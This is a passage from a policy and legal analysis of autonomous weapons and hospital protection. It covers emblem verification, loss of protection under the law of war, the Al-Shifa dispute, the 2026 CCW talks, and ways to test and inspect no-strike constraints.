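- **Level 3:** The attacker also verified it. Only the attacker can supply this proof.

Suppose a drone hits a clinic at 3:10 a.m. If an independent receiver nearby recorded a valid emblem at 3:09, that would nearly establish Level 1, but jamming might have prevented the drone from receiving a signal that was clear on the ground. Level 2 would require evidence that the drone received the emblem, such as a query logged by a tag at the clinic. Level 3 would require a record from the drone or its operators.

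Fainchtein and colleagues treat Levels 2 and 3 as incompatible with checking an emblem undetected. The conflict is clearest at Level 2. If the clinic can prove that a drone queried its emblem, it had that evidence before the strike and could have warned nearby air defences. An attacker that feared such a warning would not query the emblem.

At Level 3 the attacker holds the proof, so a weapon could store a sealed record of its checks for investigators to open after the war, when secrecy would matter less. But investigators could trust that the record was complete only if someone had inspected the weapon. A loitering munition would also destroy the record when it exploded, unless it had sent a copy first. Fainchtein and colleagues illustrate Level 3 with a customs officer who signs a record of checking a diplomatic bag. An army may have more reason than the officer to hide its record, because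 the record could be evidence against it.

The attacker also has a reason to want records. Hinck and colleagues point out that a drone with a limited radio link may spare a target because of an emblem without its operators finding out. The operators could not then investigate whether the enemy was abusing the emblem, and might stop trusting it.

Level 1 is compatible with secret checking, but it makes removal harder because anyone who obtains an outside record proving that a clinic displayed an emblem on Tuesday can still learn this after the clinic takes the emblem down. To limit this, the clinic could compute a fingerprint of each signed entry combined with a secret random number and send only the fingerprint to an independent time-stamping service, which would learn nothing about the clinic's location. After an attack, the clinic could release the entry and the random number to prove that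 the entry existed beforehand. It would still need a witness or a receiver to show that it was transmitting the emblem when the drone arrived.

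## Deciding when protection is lost and who may lift the constraint

A signed emblem or a correct list entry can establish that a building is a hospital, but not what fighters are doing inside it. If they misuse the hospital, it can lose its special protection, and part of it may become a lawful target. A constraint with no exceptions would then forbid more than the law does. Its designers therefore have to decide whether anyone may lift it, and on what evidence.

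### The rule for hospitals

A hospital loses its special protection only if acts harmful to the enemy, outside its humanitarian function, continue after a warning.

The treaties do not define harmful acts. According to the ICRC legal advisers Rao and Breitegger (2025), the ICRC includes any act that has the purpose or effect of harming the other side by helping or hindering military operations. Firing from a hospital counts, except in individual self-defence. So does using it as an arms store, an observation post or a shelter for able-bodied fighters.

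The treaties list some things that do not count as harmful acts. Staff may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, and sentries may guard the building. Doctors may treat wounded fighters, whose rifles may stay in a storeroom until they are handed over to the proper service. The ICRC's commentary says to treat conduct as harmless when in doubt.

Permitted conduct can look much like misuse from a distance. Most of the examples in the table come from Gillard's *Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict* (2026) and Jourdan's *When loss of protection does not permit attack* (2026).

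| What an observer might detect | Innocent explanation | Harmful act |
|---|---|---|
| Armed men at the gate | Sentries are keeping looters out. | Able-bodied fighters are sheltering inside. |
| Rifles in a storeroom | Staff took them from patients. | Fighters are using the hospital as an arms store. |
| A cluster of fighters' phones | Wounded fighters arrived after a battle. | A communications unit has moved in. |
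| An ambulance blocking a bridge | It broke down. | Its crew parked it there to stop the enemy. |
| A field hospital beside a command post | Medical needs determined the site. | Commanders put it there to shield the post. |

The warning gives people a chance to find out which explanation is right and to stop any misuse. Gillard recommends telling the hospital's managers in detail what is happening, where and when. The warning should also go to the authority responsible for the hospital and to the force misusing it. In Yemen, a belligerent told a medical organisation that fighters had gathered near one of its facilities, and the managers persuaded the fighters to move.

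The warning must set a reasonable time limit whenever appropriate. Fighters who have hidden weapons in a hospital far from any battle should get more time to remove them than fighters shooting from a hospital's windows get to stop. Under some military manuals, troops returning fire need not give a warning. Rao and Breitegger reply that military necessity never excuses failing to warn. The dispute matters less if troops can radio or shout a warning within seconds, but an autonomous weapon may have nobody nearby to do so.

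Armies seldom seem to give these warnings. Gillard found no reports of any before attacks on medical facilities in Ukraine, Sudan, Yemen or Myanmar.

If the misuse continues after the warning, the hospital still has the protection of an ordinary civilian object, so an attacker may strike it only if it also meets the test for a military objective. Jourdan imagines a remote medical post where an armed group has hidden obsolete radios that it has no plans to use. Hiding them may be a harmful act, but destroying them would bring no military advantage, so soldiers could search the post and seize the radios but could not bomb the post. An ICRC commentary says such cases are hard to conceive of, and they may well be rare.

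More often, the test limits how much of the hospital an attacker may strike. Usually only the misused rooms or buildings become military objectives. Proportionality and precautions still apply, and Gillard concludes that only a very limited operation against part of a hospital is ever likely to be lawful.

The treaties don't state whether special protection returns when the misuse stops. Gillard and the ICRC advisers lean towards saying it does, though an enemy may demand more assurance after repeated misuse. Conditions at a hospital can change within months. In January 2026 MSF suspended non-critical work at Nasser hospital in Gaza after its staff saw masked armed men and a suspected movement of weapons. It resumed its core activities in April, after the authorities restricted the entry of weapons and armed people. If a military had deleted the hospital from its no-strike list in January,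 the hospital would have stayed off the list until someone remembered to restore it.

### The dispute over Al-Shifa

Israeli troops entered Al-Shifa, Gaza's largest hospital, on 15 November 2023. Israel said Hamas had its main headquarters there and used tunnels under the buildings. It argued that "continued military use by Hamas" had compromised the hospital's protected status. It also said it had given the authorities in Gaza 12 hours to end all military activity inside. Hamas and the hospital's managers denied that the hospital was a military base.

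The UN human rights office (OHCHR) found that attacks on and near the hospital grounds between 3 and 17 November killed at least 25 Palestinians, including three medical workers, and damaged the intensive care unit and oxygen pipelines (*Attacks on hospitals during the escalation of hostilities in Gaza*, 2024, reprinted in *Documentación II. Palestine*, 2025). When the troops withdrew on 24 November, the hospital was almost completely out of action.

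Israel published videos of tunnels and of weapons it said it had found in a room used for MRI scans, but OHCHR could not verify Israel's claims about Al-Shifa. Dawn quotes the OHCHR report's broader finding that Israel's allegations about Gaza's hospitals "have remained vague and broad", and that public information appeared to contradict some of them. Israel had already rejected similar findings in an earlier OHCHR report. Its government's *Israel Rejects OHCHR's Update Report* (2024) calls them "absurd conclusions" and accuses the office of ignoring extensive evidence of how Hamas exploits civilian buildings.

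Other evidence supports part of Israel's account. In January 2024 US officials disclosed an intelligence assessment that Hamas and an allied group had used the complex to command some forces, store some weapons and hold a few hostages. But a Washington Post analysis in December 2023 had found no evidence that anyone could enter the tunnels from the wards.

Fighters probably used part of the complex, but that does not establish that it was the headquarters Israel described or that the harm to patients was proportionate. The attacker's duties to patients also continued after its troops took control. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2025) accuses Israeli forces of committing war crimes while they occupied hospitals, including cutting off water and electricity to the sick and wounded.

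Gillard judges that the warnings Israel made public did not identify the alleged acts clearly enough. A hospital director told to end "all military activities" would not know which room to search. More than a year later, OHCHR still could not verify the claims, and a drone above the hospital would have had far less evidence than OHCHR.

### Objects that become targets through use

A tank is a military objective by nature, but a bus or truck is one only while it serves the military. The ICRC argues that a target profile cannot easily capture such temporary use. A profile that matches the utility trucks enemy soldiers have taken over also matches similar trucks carrying families away from the fighting.

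Better sensors would help only partly. A camera might detect soldiers climbing into a truck, but it could not confirm an hour later, on another road, that they were still inside. Anyone who activates an autonomous weapon against such trucks has to judge in advance how each one will be used when the weapon finds it. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature.

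Hospitals are an especially hard case. An object can contribute to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and Jourdan concludes that only misuse can make a hospital a lawful target. A hospital is not military by nature, and standing on a strategic hill is not a harmful act. Purpose is ruled out because a warning cannot end a misuse that has not yet begun. An autonomous weapon would therefore have to classify a hospital entirely by its current use.

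### Perfidy and misuse of the emblem

Perfidy is the betrayal of an enemy's trust in legal protection, and Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by this means. Gunmen who approach in an ambulance and then open fire commit perfidy. Improper use of the emblem is a wider offence, which includes painting a red cross on an ammunition lorry even if its crew never fire.

In the best-known recent case, on 2 July 2008, Colombian soldiers posing as aid workers flew by helicopter to a jungle clearing and, without any shooting, tricked the FARC, a guerrilla army, into handing over 15 hostages, including the politician Ingrid Betancourt. They also captured two guerrillas. One of the soldiers wore a Red Cross emblem. President Álvaro Uribe apologised and said the man had put it on out of nerves, but video broadcast later indicated that he was wearing it before the helicopter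 landed. The ICRC deplored the misuse.

Wearing the emblem was improper whatever the motive. Whether it was also perfidy is less clear, because Additional Protocol I mainly governs wars between states. But the ICRC considers that customary law extends the ban on perfidy to civil wars, and the soldiers did capture two people. Such misuse may make fighters distrust the next real Red Cross helicopter. That trust did not collapse in Colombia, since the FARC released more hostages to a mission including the ICRC in February 2009.

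An autonomous weapon that holds fire at every emblem cannot question the people displaying it, as the guerrillas could have questioned their visitors. A trick that works on one drone will probably work on every drone with the same software. Digital signatures can expose a forged emblem, but not soldiers misusing a real hospital. Preventing such misuse takes supervision on the ground, and a 2024 expert consultation cited by Gillard concluded that most states had not clearly identified who supervises the emblem's use in wartime.

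### One hospital under an absolute constraint

Suppose an army is attacking a town that contains a hospital with 180 patients. The army has loaded the hospital's keep-out zone into the loitering munitions it sends over the town. Enemy fighters store rockets in the hospital laundry, a separate building 40 metres from the nearest ward, and fire a few each evening from the yard beside it. At noon on Monday the army sends a detailed warning that gives the fighters 24 hours to remove the rockets, but they ignore it.

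Under an absolute constraint, the munitions never strike the laundry or the yard. An army would object that this rewards hiding behind hospitals, because the rockets keep landing on its troops and the enemy has a reason to bring more. The law forbids putting the launcher beside a hospital and does not automatically make it immune from attack there.

One answer to this objection is that the army can use other weapons. It could send soldiers to seize the rockets, call on a crewed aircraft, or have an operator guide a small armed drone to the launcher. The constraint shelters the fighters only from weapons that select their own targets. But these alternatives are less useful if jamming has cut the operators' links and no crewed weapon can reach the yard, and armies want autonomous weapons partly for such conditions.

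Another objection is that the rule could endanger patients. It might attract fighters to hospitals, and a commander who cannot use a small autonomous munition may call for artillery that also hits the ward. But the commander must still choose the means that does least harm to civilians, and a human-guided drone can carry the same small warhead. The strongest humanitarian argument for an absolute constraint is that it would protect patients at a hospital like Al-Shifa from autonomous weapons even if the attacker's account of what was happening inside were wrong.

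### If a named person can lift it

The army could instead let one named general lift the constraint for the laundry for two hours. Gillard suggests that armies require higher-level authorisation for attacks expected to damage medical facilities. In *Attacks on the medical mission*, MSF's legal director, Maon (2026), wants this authorisation to come from the highest level of command.

On Tuesday afternoon the general's staff would have to confirm that the warning arrived, the deadline has passed and the rockets are still there. They would also have to show that the laundry is a military objective and estimate the harm to the patients. The software would record the general's name and reasons, and automatically restore the constraint after two hours.

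The general may be unable to open the laundry to attack without exposing the ward. A munition whose effects reach 50 metres and whose navigation error is 5 metres must stay 68.6 metres from the ward, using the earlier safety margin for keep-out zones. The laundry is 40 metres from the ward, so it remains off limits. If the effects reached 10 metres, the required distance would fall to 28.6 metres and the strike could go ahead. Under heavy jamming, however, even this munition would have to stay away from the laundry.

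Lifting the constraint also doesn't determine what the munition attacks. It might select a generator lorry in the yard because the lorry matches its target profile. The general's staff could prevent this by assigning the laundry as the target, but the munition would then no longer select its own target. A careful decision to lift the constraint therefore removes most of the need for autonomy at that site.

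Officers may object that the procedure is too slow. If approval takes 40 minutes and the fighters leave ten minutes after firing, the general can authorise a strike on the stored rockets, but the launcher will be gone. If munitions cannot accept removals from the no-strike list in flight, as a safeguard against false messages, any already in the air would have to return to their crew. A human-guided weapon would be faster against the launcher. The general could also lift the constraint for a whole day, but in that time the fighters might leave and nurses might move patients into the laundry.

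Humanitarian organisations worry instead that the general whose signature is required belongs to the attacking side. Maon argues that the loss of protection can no longer be left to "one-sided and secret military intelligence". At Al-Shifa, Israel's military publicly insisted that Hamas was using the hospital, so a general would very probably have signed if a rule had required it.

A signature would still make one person answerable and limit the permission to one building for two hours. Gillard suggests that a neutral state or the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, created under Additional Protocol I, could check allegations as they arise. Both sides would have to accept the investigator, which is difficult during a war.

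### If the weapon can lift it

In the most permissive design, the munition lifts the constraint when its software determines that the hospital has lost protection. On Monday evening it detects a flash and a hot metal tube in the yard. The deadline in the warning is still hours away, so the software must at least have that deadline as an input. Programmers can supply it, but it is much harder to write software that can distinguish a launcher from hospital equipment, establish that the misuse is continuing, and weigh 180 patients against a few rockets.

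Software in a munition would have to be extraordinarily accurate to judge better than people whether a hospital has lost protection, because most hospitals are not hiding fighters. Suppose such munitions assess hospitals 1,000 times and misuse is real in only ten cases. If the software recognises nine of those ten and wrongly reports misuse in 2 per cent of the other 990, it lifts the constraint correctly nine times and wrongly about 20 times. More than two-thirds of its decisions to lift would expose a hospital that had done nothing to lose protection. Supporters could argue that the munition reacts within seconds and needs no radio link, and that tired or angry people also make terrible mistakes, as the strikes on the Kunduz hospital and the World Central Kitchen convoy showed.

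Commanders also have reasons to refuse this design. An enemy who learned what lifts the constraint could stage a rocket launch in a hospital yard and film the resulting strike. The commander would then have to answer for a strike that nobody had chosen. Engineers could require several kinds of evidence before the constraint lifts, which would make the weapon harder to fool but slower to respond to real attacks.

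Humanitarian organisations' main objection is that people must judge whether an attack is lawful. A warning also gives the hospital a chance to answer. If the army had mistaken wounded fighters' phones for a communications unit, the hospital director could call an officer to explain, but would have no way to explain it to a munition. Supporters might respond that an officer can handle the warning and the reply, leaving the munition only to confirm that the misuse continues. The officer then makes the main decision, and the software can safely have a veto. If the general has lifted the constraint on the laundry and the munition detects an ambulance beside it, the software could restore the constraint, and the army would lose one strike if the software was wrong.

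An army with human-guided weapons in reach gives up little by barring its autonomous weapons from ever attacking hospitals, because it can use the human-guided ones if a hospital loses its protection. An army without them will probably insist on some way to lift the constraint. If so, only a named person should be able to lift it, never the weapon, and only for one building and a few hours.

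## Requiring the constraint and verifying that it works

No treaty requires an autonomous weapon to carry a no-strike list or stay out of a keep-out zone. The general duty to check targets may already come close to requiring these constraints, and states have spent three years discussing more specific rules. But a requirement helps a hospital only if the constraint works, and neither the enemy nor an aid organisation has much reason to trust a military's assurance that it does.

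### Whether existing law requires the check

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires militaries to do everything feasible to verify a target, including checking that it is not "subject to special protection". The article does not mention lists or emblems and leaves the method to each military.

The duty is demanding but not absolute. Sari (2026) recounts in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that negotiators in the 1970s rejected a draft that would have required attackers to ensure that every target was a military objective. A commander who searched properly and still missed a clinic has not necessarily broken the law. States disagree about how sure the commander must be. Norway requires that the target be more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires a good-faith belief based on more than speculation.

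Under any of these standards, an army that has a clinic's coordinates in its database would find it hard to justify leaving them out of an autonomous weapon it sends over the town. Checking a target's location against the coordinates takes a fraction of a second and almost no resources.

The rule has a loophole, because what is feasible depends on the equipment. If an army buys a weapon that cannot store a no-strike list, it can truthfully say on the day of the attack that the weapon could not check one. Sari cites two lawyers who offer ways to close the loophole. William Boothby argues that if a crewed aircraft could verify the target and an autonomous weapon could not, the army should send the aircraft. Kimberley Trapp reads the rule as requiring states to build the information-gathering capacity that their resources allow. Trapp's reading would make it hard for a rich state to defend buying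 the weapon at all, but it is one scholar's interpretation.

Sari's disagreement with the ICRC about timing matters most for emblems on unlisted clinics, because nobody can look for them until the weapon arrives. If the duty continues after activation, as Sari argues, a military whose weapon has a suitable camera may have to use it to look for emblems. On the ICRC's view, the user has to allow for unlisted clinics before activation, which probably means keeping the weapon away from places that could contain them.

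Sari also disputes the ICRC's claim that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine. When a person activates an autonomous weapon, there is no individual target to assess yet, so if only people may make that assessment, every autonomous weapon is unlawful. The ICRC does not go that far. Sari would let a machine do all the target verification if it is accurate enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm, though people must take part where they could feasibly verify targets more reliably. The argument is hard to fault, but its conclusion depends on the machine's accuracy, which is still unknown for emblems.

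*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, published in the Texas National Security Review in December 2025, argues that critics apply the wrong standard when they call autonomous weapons unlawful for being unable to reliably tell lawful targets from protected ones. It argues that distinction mainly governs how people use a weapon. An anti-tank weapon might mistake a civilian construction vehicle for a tank, but using it could still be lawful if destroying the enemy's armour was critical, no more discriminating weapon was available, and the expected civilian harm was not excessive.

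The article also relies on the Rendulic rule, named after a German general tried at Nuremberg, under which courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Infantry clearing a trench can see which enemies are too badly wounded to fight, but a helicopter crew often can't, so the crew is held to a lower standard. For listed hospitals, however, the rule counts against the attacker, because the clinic's coordinates were available in the army's own database, whatever the weapon's sensors could detect.

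The article is right that the lack of a no-strike list does not by itself make a weapon unlawful. Existing law therefore gives hospitals only limited help here. Lawyers can seldom object to the missing constraint itself and have to object to a particular attack, usually after it has happened.

### The limits the ICRC wants

The ICRC wants new rules that would apply before anyone launches an autonomous weapon. In August 2026 it proposed two additions to the CCW group's draft. One would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence of people or whose target profiles represent people. The other would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and military radars. The ICRC has also called for limits on how long these weapons operate, over what area and in which situations. Without such limits, a user could hardly foresee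 every strike the weapon might make.

The restriction to military objectives by nature would make it unlawful for an autonomous weapon to target a hospital, even after a warning had expired, because a hospital can become a military objective only through misuse. The treaty would in effect contain the absolute constraint that armies are likely to resist. The restriction would not stop a weapon from attacking a radar vehicle parked against the hospital wall, because the vehicle is still military by nature. The weapon would still need a keep-out zone to prevent that attack.

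The ban on targeting people would also help, because a weapon that attacks only tanks and radars is not designed to select a hospital's armed sentries or an ambulance crew.

### What states agreed in 2026

A draft by the CCW's expert group once included most of these limits. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) would have had states restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of attacks. It also provided for a defined perimeter, and for a way to deactivate the weapon in time or a self-destruct or self-disabling mechanism. According to the ICRC, the draft also restricted targets to military objectives by nature, but that restriction was gone by July 2026.

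Some of this was already in the group's 2023 report, which said states should limit targets, duration and scope where necessary, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

The 2026 negotiations dropped a paragraph that dealt with manufacturing, among other things. On 3 September the group's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, explained that he had removed it because some delegations would not accept the word "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria regretted the removal, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Le Poidevin (2026) reported on the last day of the session that diplomats were unsure of getting any agreement.

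They did get one that night. In den Bosch later summarised the adopted elements at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements define the weapons, confirm that the law of war applies, and require human judgement and control to ensure compliance with it. They also call for measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, on the basis that people can understand the weapon's use and likely effects.

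Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions, and that the group's final version no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Traceability matters most for investigators, because it lets them reconstruct how a weapon came to select a target. Neither the chair's summary nor Human Rights Watch's account mentions no-strike lists, emblems or a maximum area or duration for an attack.

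The report also creates no obligations by itself. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said so when it accepted the text, and added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

By then 76 states wanted treaty negotiations. Seventy of them were among the CCW's 128 members, a majority, but the CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Austria warned that another round of discussion without a clear aim would settle nothing. In October, seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiation and a draft treaty in 2027. The Peruvian diplomat who was to chair the relevant committee suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

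Russia told the United Nations meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. In its view, existing law already applies in full, each state should decide how to exercise human control, and autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. The United States has preferred non-binding commitments, such as the political declaration on military AI it launched in 2023. China supported developing rules within the CCW, under a mandate that everyone could accept.

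On the last night of the November conference, supporters of a treaty gave up one phrase after another, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be legally binding. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that talks will continue until 2028.

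Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to pursue rules outside the CCW. States that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines did this in 1997, but Russia, the United States and China never joined the treaty they negotiated. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set strong limits for its members and influence other states, but it would probably not bind the militaries with the most advanced weapons.

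### A state's own legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state party to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review and need not publish the result. The United States is not a party to the protocol and reviews weapons under its own rules. Türkiye, also not a party, stated for the record that each state would carry out the reviews mentioned in the CCW report according to its own obligations.

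A reviewer who accepts that the rule of distinction governs how weapons are used could approve an autonomous weapon with no constraint, since it could be used lawfully in some places, such as the open sea. A conditional approval would be more useful. The reviewer might allow the weapon to be used over a town only with a no-strike list less than 48 hours old, a tested keep-out function and a warhead below a certain size. Commanders would then have a written limit to follow, and investigators could compare that limit with what happened.

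The reviewer also has to decide which later changes require a new review. Replacing the software that estimates the weapon's position clearly should. So should adding a new target profile, which changes what the weapon attacks but is easy to overlook because it may reach the weapon as an ordinary data file. Adding a clinic to the no-strike list should not, because the list would never be current if every addition required a review.

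### What 3,000 successful trials can show

A legal review is no more reliable than its test results. Suppose testers run a weapon through 3,000 independent trials in which it would strike a listed site without the constraint, and the constraint prevents the strike every time.

The calculation is the same as for the emblem test. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row is:

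0.999^3000 ≈ 0.0497

A weapon with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher would get through 3,000 trials without a failure less than 5 per cent of the time. If testers see no failures in 3,000 trials, they can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n*, at the same level of confidence.

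With one failure, the testers would need considerably more trials to support the same limit, about 4,740 including the failed one, and with two failures about 6,290. They have to fix the number of trials in advance, because if they keep testing until the figures look good, the stated confidence is too high.

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may still be too high. If the constraint has to act 5,000 times during a war, that rate would lead to about five strikes on listed sites.

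The result also covers only the conditions of the trials. In this invented example, the testers ran most of the 3,000 trials with good satellite navigation, because that was easiest to arrange:

| Navigation during the trials | Trials, all successful | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2,400 | 1 in 800 |
| Jammed | 500 | 1 in 167 |
| Spoofed | 100 | 1 in 34 |

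An enemy that spoofs navigation around a town can subject every weapon there to the conditions in the bottom row. The overall figure of 1 in 1,000 is then a poor measure of the risk to the town's hospital. Testers should run most of their trials under the conditions they fear most, even though the overall result will look worse.

The trials must also be independent. If testers simulate the same approach to the same hospital 3,000 times, the software will probably do the same thing each time, and they will have learned about only one approach. They need to vary the sites, directions, weather, navigation errors and faults in the no-strike list. Simulation makes thousands of runs practical, but some flights must use the real weapon, perhaps with no warhead and carried under an aircraft, to show that the simulation is realistic.

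A software update makes it uncertain again whether the constraint works, because the 3,000 trials tested the old version. The 2023 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons calls for new software tests after changes, to check that safety features still work. Rerunning the recorded trials takes little effort and can catch many mistakes, but not those that appear only in situations nobody recorded.

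Verification can take less work if the constraint is a separate layer, as in Arkin's ethical governor, because engineers can update target selection without changing the constraint. Most of the earlier evidence about the constraint then still applies, and they can concentrate on checking the connection between the two parts. A layer that only compares positions with boundaries may be small enough for a mathematical proof that it never approves a point inside a zone. Such a proof covers every possible input, but it assumes that the position, the list of zones and the computer are all correct, and an enemy would attack these.

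### Letting outsiders inspect the weapon

A state that trusts its own tests may still want to convince its enemy that the weapon obeys the constraint, especially if it hopes for the same restraint in return. The most direct way is to let inspectors examine the weapon and its source code and watch it hold fire in tests. The inspectors could establish that the software version on that unit responds correctly in the situations they try.

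No military will let an enemy inspect everything about a weapon, because the code might reveal which radar signals the weapon recognises, how well its sensors work and how to make it abort. Inspectors could avoid part of this problem by testing the weapon without looking inside it. They would choose some imaginary hospital sites, feed the weapon simulated navigation and sensor data, and see only whether it fires or holds fire. Britain and Norway developed a similar approach for nuclear warheads, using a device that shows whether a measurement matches expectations without disclosing the measurement.

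A sealed-box test has to be a surprise, or the owner could prepare software that behaves well only at the expected test sites. It also needs a large enough random sample. If 100 drones in an arsenal of 10,000 lack the constraint, inspectors have to test about 295 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. They can choose only from the drones the owner has declared.

The owner can disable the constraint once the inspectors have left. A technician might install other software, but it would be simpler to leave the inspected code untouched and load an empty no-strike list, set the safety margin to zero or give the constraint a false position.

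Software attestation deals with some of these tricks. When the weapon starts up, a secure chip computes a fingerprint of the software, combines it with a fresh random number from the inspectors, and signs the result. If the fingerprint matches that of the version the inspectors examined, they know the chip has measured the same software and don't have to read the code again. The fingerprint should also cover the no-strike list and the settings, because otherwise a weapon with an empty list would pass.

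The inspectors have to trust the chip's maker, which is likely to be a supplier to the weapon's owner. They also need to know that the computer containing the chip controls the warhead. An owner could leave the approved computer in place, still sending accurate reports, and wire a second computer to the detonator. Attestation also shows only what software was running at the time of the check. Continuous reports would help, but the weapon would have to transmit during its mission, which could reveal its position, and jamming could block the reports.

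A stronger version would make the detonator refuse to arm unless the chip measured the approved software and a current list. That would seriously hinder a drone crew or brigade that wanted to bypass the rule. The United States has long used coded locks on nuclear weapons for a similar purpose, to stop local troops from using them without authority. But the lock does not restrain the government that holds the codes, and a state that builds its own detonators can build some without the lock. Attestation therefore helps a high command control its own units much more than it reassures an enemy.

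### Logs and evidence from the ground

A weapon's log could record the version of the no-strike list, the weapon's estimated position and margin of error, matches with the list, and decisions to lift the constraint. Each entry would include a cryptographic hash of the previous one, so a later change to any entry would cause a detectable mismatch.

A military could rewrite the whole chain of entries in its log. To prevent this, it could send the latest fingerprint to a neutral state every day. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the operations. If investigators obtain the log after the war, they can check whether it matches the deposited fingerprint. The military could also deposit a fingerprint of the no-strike list before launch, which would settle whether a clinic was on the list the weapon carried.

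Sealing a log shows that nobody has changed it since it was deposited, but not that the entries were true when the weapon recorded them. Numbering every weapon and every entry would at least expose gaps, such as a drone that left the factory and exploded but has no log. The owner can still refuse to release a log's contents.

After a strike, outsiders can examine the wreckage. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned what the Russian drone's software was looking for because its computer survived and the memory was unencrypted. A more careful military would encrypt the memory, and a larger warhead would destroy it.

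Outsiders can also learn something from where the weapons land, without inspecting the weapons themselves. In the earlier worked example, keep-out zones covered 19 per cent of the area when navigation was good. If 200 autonomous weapons struck that area and their targets were spread evenly, about 38 would land inside the zones without a constraint. If investigators found only two there, either the constraint was working or somebody was choosing targets carefully. If they found 35, the owner's assurances that the constraint worked would be very hard to believe.

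Real targets aren't spread evenly, and investigators would have to work out which craters came from autonomous weapons. The method also needs data from many strikes, so it comes too late to help the first hospitals hit. But it measures whether hospitals are being hit, which is what matters to patients, and it needs little cooperation from the military concerned. Investigators used satellite images in much the same way for Sri Lanka's no-fire zones. It seems to be the hardest outside check for a determined owner to defeat.

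### What the mine rules required

CCW states have already agreed on a numerical reliability standard for a safeguard built into a weapon. The technical annex to Amended Protocol II of 1996 sets limits for anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. No more than 10 per cent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a backup that disables it, and with both mechanisms, no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

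The backup, which the protocol calls self-deactivation, relies on an essential component, such as a battery, running out permanently. It works without anyone sending a command or the mine having to recognise anything. Once the battery is dead, the mine can no longer function as designed, although its explosive may still be dangerous.

The two-part standard is also easier to test than a single limit of 1 in 1,000. If self-destruction fails in at most 10 per cent of mines and the backup fails in at most 1 per cent of those, the combined failure rate is at most 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. At 95 per cent confidence, 29 trials without a failure support the first figure and 299 support the second. The total is 328 trials, compared with about 3,000 for the single limit, although confidence in the combined figure is somewhat lower. This method works only if the two mechanisms fail independently. They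 might not in extreme cold, which could stop the timer and also slow the draining of the battery.

A similar arrangement for an autonomous weapon might combine a keep-out zone with a battery too small to take it beyond the agreed area. The battery limit would protect every hospital outside that area, even if the no-strike list was empty and the software had failed, but it would not protect hospitals inside the area. Inspectors could measure the battery without seeing any code, so limits on duration and range are easier to verify than a no-strike list. That is a good reason to include them in a treaty, even though they are much cruder.

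The protocol has no inspectors. Its members report on their own compliance every year and consult one another about problems, and states that could not meet the technical standard immediately were allowed to defer compliance for up to nine years. The United States, Russia and China all joined, so three powers that rejected a complete ban on anti-personnel mines accepted a precise reliability standard, possibly because it let them keep the weapon. States now working on autonomous weapons could ask for a similar figure, such as a maximum rate at which a keep-out function may fail under jamming.

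The comparison with mines is limited because a drone's compliance is harder to verify. A deminer can check whether a mine has deactivated after 120 days, as it should. Checking whether a drone obeyed its keep-out zone requires knowing the list it used, its position and the targeting decision, and that information is lost when the drone explodes. A drone's owner can also change its software within hours, whereas the manufacturer builds the timer into the mine.

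### Armed groups with home-built drones

Most of these checks require a state with lawyers, testers and an arsenal that can be inspected. An armed group can buy a small drone and a cheap computer, download software that detects vehicles, and attach a grenade. It will not conduct an Article 36 review, and its drone will have no secure chip that lets outsiders verify the installed software.

Organised armed groups must respect hospitals in civil wars, and Amended Protocol II binds every party to a civil war on a member state's territory. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons designed to attack people, partly because armed groups could acquire or modify them. According to United Nations transcripts, Armenia asked the CCW group to address the transfer and diversion of such weapons, but the revised draft of 3 September did not do so.

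Supply controls can help restrict explosives, detonators and complete weapons. They are much less promising for the electronics, which are also used in toys, cameras and farm equipment. Despite heavy sanctions, Russia had Nvidia computers for the drones it sent to Zaporizhzhia.

An armed group that wants to avoid hospitals could add a basic constraint fairly easily. ArduPilot, a widely used free autopilot program, already lets users mark areas that the drone must not enter. Aid organisations could publish hospital outlines in a format that such programs can load. They would have to include only hospitals whose locations are already common knowledge, because a group that attacks hospitals could use the same file to find them.

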